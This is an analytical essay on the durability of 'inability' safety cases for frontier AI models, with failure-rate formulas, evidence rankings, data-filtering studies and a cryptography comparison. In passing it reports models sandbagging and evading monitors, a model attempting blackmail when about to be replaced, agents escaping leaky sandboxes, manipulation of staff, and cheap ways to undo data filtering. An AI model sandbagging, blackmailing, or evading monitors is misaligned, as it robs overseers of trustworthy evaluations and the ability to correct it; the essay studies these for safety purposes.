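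Irregular's hardest challenges, which it calls "Elite", also remained unsolved by both Sol and GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra did much better at every lower level. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the experts needed for novel weapons is only three months old, and Google's finding that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end is two months old. Google and Anthropic reached different conclusions about AI research within a month of each other, but they could both be right, because Anthropic was describing what it expected and Google what it had seen.

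These findings concern either very recent models or levels of ability well above what models have reached, so they have not had much time to fail. They are also getting harder to replace when they go out of date. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

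All of these findings also assume that the model tried. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. That evidence came mostly from experiments in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. But a developer that bases a finding on a low score from Astra can no longer assume it would notice if the model had held back.

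## How much weight should an inability argument get?

Most of the findings about biology and hacking seem to have been right about the model that developers tested, and went out of date when a stronger model arrived. Capability-ceiling claims have a worse record, since between 20% and 71% of them have probably failed so far. How much those older failures should make us doubt a safety case depends on why they happened.

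### Does the record of older claims transfer?

The main reason to think that the record of failed claims doesn't weaken inability arguments is the difference in scope. A new invention can disprove a claim about the limits of a whole method without affecting a claim about what one finished model cannot do. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 planning tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best specialised program. A claim made in 2020 that GPT-3 could not prove the Riemann hypothesis would still be correct today.

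The causes of the older failures support this view. On the lenient count, ten ceiling claims failed, nine of them because a new or newly trained system did the task. The tenth, Apple's claim about long puzzles, failed largely because people tested and used existing models better. The critics would have a much better record if they had said only that the models of their day could not do these tasks, although nobody checked how much more skilled users could have done with those models.

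However, people who write safety cases, like people who predict limits, can name a prerequisite that turns out to be unnecessary. Dreyfus thought good chess required a human player's sense of which parts of the board look promising, but Deep Blue won without it. Google DeepMind thought severe harm from scheming required exceptional stealth, but CrowdStrike's faulty update got past ordinary checks without any stealth.

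Critics and testers can also treat a limit as fixed when anyone can change it. Newport concluded that language models can't plan because information goes through the network only once, but a model that writes out its reasoning runs the network thousands of times. A tester makes a similar error by capping a hacking test at 2.5 million tokens and concluding that the model can't manage tasks longer than about two hours. Both groups can also mistake a failed test for an inability. Anyone who saw an OpenAI model do badly on SCAN's length test and didn't try a better prompt would have made that mistake.

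The reasons these claims failed also apply to safety cases, but the failure rate mostly doesn't. Recent ceiling claims failed about once for every five years that a claim had stood, and that rate largely reflects how fast developers build new systems. It matters for a safety case only if the case covers systems that don't exist yet. DeepMind's argument covered such systems because it extended to immediate successors. Any case for a model that its developer keeps updating also covers them.

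### Can a test show that a model is unable to do something?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no test can set an upper bound on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers have brought out everything the model can do. A successful test sets only a lower bound, by proving that the model can do at least what was tested.

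In a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a block of memory. About two months later, in Project Naptime, Google security researchers gave the same model better software to work with. It then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Kaur seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart by calculating upper bounds from clean test results. For instance, no harmful answers to 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. But Kaur also points out that this rate depends on how the testers asked and how they scored the answers, as well as on the model, so the bound holds only for that way of testing. Barnett and Thiergart are talking about what the model could do under any method, including ones nobody has thought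 of.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that when the danger is misuse, testers only need to find more of a model's capabilities than attackers could. Testers have some advantages, since they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, but they lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. Testers can probably find more than amateurs could, but perhaps not more than a hostile state. Barnett and Thiergart also think current tests fall well short of this standard.

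The concession doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, because such a model might use abilities that people had failed to bring out. It might also learn a missing skill from information it finds while working. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task could therefore be closer to doing the whole task than its scores suggest.

Taken literally, their argument would rule out even well-founded claims of inability. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which nobody seriously expects to cause a catastrophe. We are confident about this mainly because GPT-2 has failed tests of tasks far easier than any dangerous one. The GPT-4 Turbo example is also a weaker objection than it looks. The model's score of 5% had already shown that it could exploit some of the flaws, so nobody could honestly have cited that score as evidence of inability. The example shows that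 a low score can badly understate how often a model will succeed, but not that a model that fails at everything easier might succeed at something harder.

### Models near the threshold

The British government's AI Security Institute gives inability arguments more credit, at least for weak models. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says the template sets out a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. But it says confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach a danger threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold itself and sandbagging start to matter more.

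The same test gives much stronger evidence that a model is below the danger threshold when the model scores far below it. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50. If a model scores 10, the test would have to understate its ability by a factor of five for the conclusion to be wrong. If it scores 45, an error of about 11% is enough.

Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working well before AI becomes superhuman. They think a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as making enough money online to pay for copies of itself. Buhl and colleagues also expect early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to rely on other arguments. They warn that these other arguments don't yet have well-established methods behind them, and that developers will need them just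 when the stakes are higher.

The most reasonable position here seems to be that inability arguments suit weak models and deserve less weight as models approach the thresholds. For the leading models of late 2026, this has much the same consequences as Barnett and Thiergart's position, because those models have already reached the thresholds for hacking and for known biological weapons, or come so close that their developers can't rule it out. The two positions still differ on smaller models, and on abilities such as designing novel weapons, where the leading models may still fall short.

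The arguments that replace inability arguments also contain inability claims. The AI Security Institute notes that a case based on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Clymer and colleagues give control arguments the same structure as inability arguments, because a control argument has to show that users and models are unable to get around the developer's restrictions. For example, the developer claims that the model can't get malicious software past a monitor, rather than that it can't write malicious software. Sandbagging and weak elicitation can undermine either claim.

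A safety case can also keep an inability argument as supporting evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, which uses DeepMind's argument about scheming only to build confidence. RobotCorp replaced DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a measurable threshold, but its case still lacked adequate definitions of "stealth" and "basic situational awareness". The plan is to delete that part of the case. The new parts, about control, are not obviously stronger, because nobody has yet gathered the evidence for them.

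### Would deep limits justify more trust?

Someone who thinks language models have deep limits has reason to trust inability arguments for longer. A failed test is stronger evidence of inability if it comes with an explanation of why the model failed and why a better prompt would not help. For example, if language models can't predict the physical consequences of actions, one that fails at planning laboratory work will probably keep failing, whoever uses it.

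The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release about a study of language models, drew a conclusion about safety directly from a limit on the models' abilities. The researchers ran thousands of experiments and concluded that apparently new abilities in larger models came from following instructions, memory, skill with language and learning from examples in the prompt. According to the press release, models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" and developers could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", although people could still misuse them.

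OpenAI released o1 the next month. The researchers could reply that o1 can reason because OpenAI trained it to, not because it grew larger, so their scientific claim may still hold. But that claim never supported the conclusion about safety, since a dangerous ability is just as dangerous when it comes from deliberate training. One of the researchers, Iryna Gurevych, was more careful and said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

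Current statements that apply this reasoning to safety cases are hard to find, and LeCun comes closest to making one. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He also said there that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and he opposed calls to slow development down (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He expects progress to be too gradual for any system to suddenly become powerful enough to take over.

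But in the same remarks LeCun said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That exception covers hacking and much of AI research, and people already know how to make existing weapons. So even if he is right about the limits of language models, his view gives little support to inability arguments about most of the dangers developers test for. It would best support arguments about novel weapons and anything that requires skilled physical work.

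LeCun himself doesn't always argue from inability. When asked about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" and called such incidents preventable (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A sandbox is a closed-off computer environment meant to contain a program. Better sandboxes would be a form of control, which would be unnecessary if the agents were too weak to do damage.

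Other sceptics put a time limit on their reassurance. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) says that machines are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be eventually. This view is compatible with accepting an inability argument for the next few months, but it gives no reason to accept one for the next ten years.

### How does the risk of failure grow with time?

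An inability argument can fail because its conclusion was false from the start, or because something later makes it false, such as better software or cheaper computing. Let *e* be the chance that the conclusion is already false when the developer reaches it. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which true conclusions are overtaken by events, and *T* the length of the safety case's validity period in years. If *r* is constant, a conclusion that is true at the start has a chance of exp(−*rT*) of still being true at the end, where exp is the exponential function. The chance that the argument fails at some point in the period is therefore

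1 − (1 − *e*)exp(−*rT*)

Suppose *e* is 0.08, as in the earlier example of a model that failed 50 times in a test that might have hidden its ability. Suppose *r* is 0.5, so that a true conclusion lasts two years on average. The chance that the conclusion holds for half a year is 0.92 × 0.78, or about 72%, so the chance that it fails is about 28%. Neither input is an estimate for any real model.

The next table keeps *e* at 0.08 and varies the other two inputs. The middle column uses the rate at which recent ceiling claims failed. The left column might suit a finished model far below the threshold, and the right column might suit a model that people are rapidly learning to use better.

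| Period | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 month | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| 3 months | 9% | 12% | 19% |
| 6 months | 10% | 17% | 28% |
| 1 year | 12% | 25% | 44% |
| 2 years | 17% | 38% | 66% |
| 5 years | 28% | 66% | 92% |

When *r* is 0.5, the risk of being overtaken after two months already matches the risk of having been wrong from the start. Perfect testing (*e* = 0) would reduce the six-month risk from 28% to 22%, while halving the period would reduce it to 19%. When *r* is 0.05, most of the six-month risk comes from the original test, so better testing would help far more than a shorter period.

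The formula has some weaknesses. The rate probably isn't constant, since a model with a large safety margin should be fairly safe at first and less safe as people find better ways to use it. The two inputs are also related, because a model near the threshold is easier to misjudge and easier to push over it.

It can also be unclear which input an error belongs to. GPT-4 Turbo could have exploited all those buffer overflows when it was first tested, but perhaps nobody had yet written the software to make it do so. If the claim was that no way of using the model would work, it was false from the start and counts towards *e*. If the claim was only that nobody could do it at the time, Project Naptime later made it false, and it counts towards *r*. A developer has to decide which claim it is making, or it will count the same risk twice or not at all.

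Barnett and Thiergart would presumably object that nobody can know *e*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* avoids numerical estimates too, partly because the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. These are good reasons to put little trust in a figure such as 28%. The formula is more useful for comparing a three-month case with a two-year one, or for checking whether an argument could be good enough even on generous assumptions.

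### Which deployments could bear a risk of 28%?

A failed inability argument leads to catastrophe only if someone, or the model itself, uses the ability to cause harm and nothing else stops it. A developer can accept a higher chance of failure when those further steps are less likely.

Clymer and colleagues suggest an example limit of 0.1% on the risk of catastrophe during a deployment. If the inability argument has a 28% chance of failing, the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe must be below about 0.35%, or one in 280. That seems achievable for some products. Buhl and colleagues give a far stricter example limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand or more people. Over half a year, the chance that a failure leads to such an event would have to be below about one in 5.7 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that.

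The harm from a needless delay matters too. Kaur's rule is to deploy a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from deploying an unsafe model. A 28% chance of failure means odds of about 0.4 to 1, so a developer with no other safeguards should rely on the argument only if being wrong would do less than about two and a half times as much harm as a needless delay. If being wrong would do a hundred times as much harm, the chance of failure would have to be at most about 1%, and the argument in the table is more likely to fail than that even on its first day.

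A 28% risk could be acceptable for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, with filters against misuse and staff who can withdraw it within hours. It could also be acceptable for a trial with a few hundred vetted users, or for a tool that summarises documents and has no internet access. If the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing, whatever the model's abilities, the chance that both the inability argument and the safeguards fail is about 1.4%. But the two failures may well be related, because a model that is stronger than its developer believes may also be better at getting around safeguards.

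The same figure would be far too high for a model that answers detailed questions about dangerous viruses without filters, or for an agent that runs part of a power grid. It would also be too high if the developer planned to publish the weights of a model that might be close to a danger threshold. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the validity period has no natural end, and attackers can fine-tune the model as freely as the testers did. Even with *r* at 0.05, the risk reaches 28% after five years and keeps rising.

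## What evidence would make an inability argument last?

An inability argument lasts longer when its evidence would hold even if people used the model differently from the testers. A low test score can go out of date as soon as someone writes a better prompt, but evidence that enriched uranium is scarce would still hold. The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how long they should hold for a finished model whose weights stay secret. The periods are rough judgements because nobody has followed enough safety cases for long enough to measure them.

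| Evidence | Should hold for | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits outside the model, such as missing materials | Years, while somebody enforces them | A new supplier, or a method that needs different materials |
| A wide safety margin | A year or more | Much better tools, or far more computing time |
| Failure on several easier prerequisites | About a year | A way to cause the harm without them |
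| Failure after fine-tuning by a skilled team | Months | Better training data, or a more skilled attacker |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge from the training data | Until the model can look the knowledge up | A search tool, or further training |
| Understanding of the model's internal mechanisms | Perhaps longest of all, but not yet usable | An incomplete account of how the model works |

### Limits outside the model

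Nuclear weapons are the best-tested example of an outside limit. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one, largely because the materials are hard to get. A chatbot that explained the physics perfectly would do little to change that.

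This kind of evidence rules out the last physical step, whatever information the model can provide. It is weaker for biology, where much of the equipment has ordinary uses, and almost useless for hacking, which takes only a computer and an internet connection. A capable model might help someone deceive a supplier, so the limit is not entirely independent of the model.

An outside limit also changes the developer's claim. "The model cannot help anyone build a nuclear weapon" becomes "nobody can build one with the model's help while governments control the materials", which is a claim about a system of people, laws and machines. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold in any realistic setting. Government control of uranium is part of every realistic setting, so it can support an inability argument, whereas an argument that relies on a sandbox the developer built is a control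 argument. In both cases the developer should name who enforces the limit and explain how the developer would find out if enforcement stopped.

### Wide margins

If the margin is wide, neither a small testing error nor a small improvement in how people use the model would take it over the threshold. To estimate when the margin will close, a developer needs a forecast of how fast ability will grow. If ability doubles every *D* months and the threshold is *M* times the measured ability, the margin closes after *D* × log<sub>2</sub> *M* months.

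Suppose the best models can manage hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and 40-hour tasks would be dangerous. The margin is a factor of 20, or about 4.3 doublings. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, it would close in 20 months. But the institute also found that a larger token budget raised the best models from about two hours to about 14. Starting from 14 hours, the margin is a factor of 2.9 and would close in seven months, so testers who used the smaller budget would overestimate the time left by 13 months.

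A forecast like this applies to new models, so a developer can use it to estimate when its next models will need a different argument. The same margin should last longer for a finished model, which improves only as people learn to use it better. These forecasts have been inaccurate so far, including for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. It therefore seems sensible to use the fastest doubling time that fits the evidence and to renew the safety case long before the forecast date.

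### Several easier prerequisites

Developers can also test for skills that a harmful act would require. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) apply this to a model that manipulates its developer's staff, for example into giving it more access. They suggest arguing that the model lacks situational awareness, strategic planning or the ability to work out what people think. They thought that models at the time probably could not carry out advanced attacks of this kind, but that such attacks would likely succeed within a few years if companies did not prepare for them.

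Several prerequisites are better than one because the argument fails only if the developer is wrong about all of them. Suppose there are three, each with a 10% chance that the model has the skill or could do without it. If the errors are independent, the chance of being wrong about all three is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance of a shared fault, such as a model that holds back on every test, that chance rises to about 5.1%, and adding a fourth prerequisite would barely reduce it.

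The usual weakness of an inability argument is that it assumes harm requires a capability that turns out to be unnecessary, as with the stealth that Google DeepMind thought scheming required. Dassanayake and colleagues themselves describe a simple attack in which a model finds compromising information about an employee and uses it for blackmail. That would not need much planning. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a simulation in which it was about to be replaced, although this does not show that the threat would have worked on a real person.

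### Fine-tuning by a team as skilled as the attacker

A model that still fails after serious fine-tuning is unlikely to succeed soon for anyone with similar skill, data and computing power. Goemans and colleagues match the testing effort to the attacker. Limited work may be enough for an argument about amateurs, but an argument about expert groups needs the best methods available. They also want testers to follow public rankings of AI agents, because a sudden jump may reveal a technique the testers did not try.

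Data is probably the hardest of an attacker's resources for a testing team to match. The computing needed to train a medium-sized model further can cost less than $100. The dataset most often used in research on dangerous biological knowledge is only a fairly harmless proxy for that knowledge, yet it and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. A team that spends heavily on computing but uses whatever examples it already has may therefore be weaker than the attacker it is supposed to represent.

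Experiments with password-locked models are still the clearest test of this evidence, and in them fine-tuning often fell short when the examples were poor. This evidence ranks below evidence of a wide margin because there is little public evidence on how a developer's own team compares with real attackers.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Filtering training data is meant to make a model less able, whereas the other methods measure what it can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, but just as well on other subjects.

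The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is still not much, and that their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. Their fixed questions also tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what somebody would need to cause harm.

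The filtered models could also use knowledge they lacked if it was supplied to them. They did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes text on the forbidden subject, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. The researchers reply that anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

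Early in 2026, filtering training data seemed like it might work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. When they removed individual words and phrases, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size.

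An inability caused by missing training data is less reassuring than it sounds. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without teaching them how to reply to check. As these models improved at the rest of the game, they fell further behind a normal model at replying to check, but became quicker to learn it. Once the missing training data was restored, the best-trained models needed less than 1% of the data a new model would need, or 3% to 7.5% counting a warm-up stage. An invented rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so the models had already learned much of what replying to check requires. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen very little of the programming language Rust caught up in a similar way.

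Filtering therefore delays an ability, and ending the delay takes less effort as models improve. Marosi and Antal could predict the delay in larger models from smaller ones, which might help a developer choose an expiry date for a safety case. The Rust result also suggests that filtering would do little against hacking. Developers want their models to program well, and a good programmer already knows much of what a hacker needs.

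Other recent studies found that filtering was cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. Filtering again had more effect on larger models, but restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest. They estimated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 for somebody who already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. In their experiments the cost rose with model size, so researchers do not yet agree whether scale helps the attacker or the defender.

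In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models again and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, although neither model had gained any knowledge before the attack. They ran short attacks, three times each, so their finding does not overturn the result for 300 million tokens, but it does show that resistance to one attack may not carry over to another.

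A stronger method trains the model to be bad at the subject as well as leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this for medicine throughout the main training. Undoing it in a model with a billion parameters took 2.1 million tokens of medical articles, compared with 0.1 million for filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.1 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 to 20 novels. (The figures are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* partly because this study measured how well models predict medical articles, not how well they answer questions.)

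It is hard to know how well filtering has worked in the leading models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering removed a third of a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge in an experiment at Anthropic. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for a model whose weights it published. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

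### Understanding how the model works

A full understanding of a model could show why it fails and whether a better prompt or tool would help. The theorems about parity do this for simplified transformers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* says that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large, real networks in terms of cause and effect. O'Brien and colleagues add that little research exists on what ignorance looks like inside a model.

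Even a perfect search for dangerous knowledge in a model would not show how quickly the model could learn it. Rosati and colleagues constructed a simple mathematical example in which the model's internal state contains no information about the right answers, yet a single training step teaches it the task. To support a lasting claim of inability, an account of a model's mechanisms would also have to cover how it learns and what it can do with tools.

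### Keeping the argument up to date

None of this evidence lasts indefinitely, so a safety case needs an expiry date. The earlier formula can supply one. If *e* is the chance that the conclusion is wrong at the start, *r* the yearly rate at which events overtake true conclusions, and *L* the largest acceptable chance of failure, the longest validity period in years is

*T* = ln((1 − *e*) / (1 − *L*)) / *r*

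where ln is the natural logarithm. With *e* at 8% and *L* at 15%, the case can run for 19 months if *r* is 0.05, but for less than five months if *r* is 0.2 and less than two if *r* is 0.5. If *e* is already above *L*, no period is short enough and the developer needs better evidence.

Some events should end the case early. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators withdraw approval immediately if it does not. A developer could agree in advance that any of these events voids its case:

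- Somebody gets the model to do the dangerous task, or a large part of it.
- A new tool or technique raises similar models' scores by more than the margin allows for.
- Attackers can afford much more computing time than the testers used.
- The weights leak.
- The model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that a company which builds a product on another company's model may not control when this happens.
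- A similar test turns out to have missed an ability in another model. This comes from a checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which also asks whether the test's designers assumed from the start that AI lacked the ability.

Retesting is easier if the developer states its computing budget in money rather than tokens. A limit of $200 per attempt buys more tokens whenever prices fall, so it keeps up with what an attacker could afford, while a limit of 50 million tokens becomes less realistic. Goemans and colleagues also want two written plans, one for revising the safety case when circumstances change and one for taking the model offline quickly.

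The developer also needs another argument ready before the margin closes. Balesni and colleagues treat the risk from scheming as the product of three probabilities: that the model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes unacceptable harm if it does. Suppose the acceptable total is 0.1% and the developer puts the first probability at 5%. The product of the other two can then be as high as 2%. Once the model can clearly scheme, the first probability is 100% and the limit on the other two falls to 0.1%, which is 20 times stricter. Safeguards that were adequate while the inability argument held may then fall far short.

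For manipulation, Dassanayake and colleagues propose safeguards that flag suspicious conversations, limit how the model can present information to staff, and prepare staff to resist it. These take time to build and test. If that takes six months and the margin is likely to close in seven, the developer has one month to start.

### What cryptographers do

Cryptographers also depend on claims that nobody can do something, and some of those claims have failed. In 1977, *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted using a 129-digit number, with an estimate that breaking the code would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers broke it in 1994, using better mathematics and computers around the world.

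Their methods have improved since then. When the American standards agency NIST wanted a new cipher in 1997, it invited designs from anyone and spent three years encouraging people to attack them. The winner, now called AES, scrambles a message in at least ten rounds. The best attacks known when NIST chose it could break a version with seven rounds, so cryptographers could see how much margin was left. AES also has a large margin against guessing. Its shortest key is 72 bits longer than the key of DES, its predecessor, which a purpose-built machine broke in less than three days in 1998. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so if computing power doubled every two years, it would take another 144 years before a machine could guess an AES key that quickly, barring a better method or a quantum computer.

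Cryptographers also plan to replace their methods. In 2005, researchers found a theoretical weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that a file is unaltered. The first working attack came in 2017, and NIST has told users to replace SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030. But public testing does not always give such long warning. SIKE, a candidate for protecting messages against quantum computers, was based on an idea that had survived for 11 years. In 2022, two researchers broke it with about an hour of computation on one processor core.

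AI developers could copy cryptography's expiry dates and its tests on easier versions of a task, but they can't always test in public as cryptographers do. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can publish the proof, and anyone can check it. Publishing proof that a model can help make a biological weapon, or inviting the public to look for it, would be reckless. Developers can open hacking tests to more people, but for biological weapons they have to rely on a few vetted experts, who will miss more than a larger group would.

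Cryptographers can also widen a margin by choosing a longer key. AI developers have no equivalent, and they have a commercial reason to narrow the margin by making models better at programming and biology. An AI model, unlike a cipher, could also hold back during a test. Cryptographers had 12 years between the first sign of trouble with SHA-1 and a working attack, whereas Anthropic had about three months between saying that its next model might need stronger safeguards and releasing it with them.

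### Rewriting a weak claim

"The model cannot help with cyberattacks" has no scope, no date and no indication of how hard anyone tried. It is also almost certainly false, since nearly any chatbot can help somebody write a more convincing fraudulent email. A developer of a small model could replace it with something like this, in which the model and all the figures are invented:

> Until 31 March 2027, we do not expect version 2.1 of Model M to enable a person without security training to take over a small company's network. This applies only to the version on our own servers, with the tools listed in the appendix. Six security specialists spent eight weeks trying to disprove this. They used a version that does not refuse requests, fine-tuned it on examples that cost $200,000 to produce, and allowed $200 of computing per attempt. It failed all 59 attempts, each on a different test network.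 The best attempt completed 8 of 32 steps, and scores stopped rising well before the computing budget was spent. We will withdraw this claim if any later attempt gets past step 16, if the weights leak, if we change the model or its tools, or if a new technique doubles the scores of similar models. We have tested filters that block requests for help with attacks, and can switch them on within a day.

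The 59 failures rule out only success rates above 5%, so they are weaker evidence than the model's failure to get more than a quarter of the way. The limit of 16 steps is the average that Claude Opus 4.6 reached on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview later completed.
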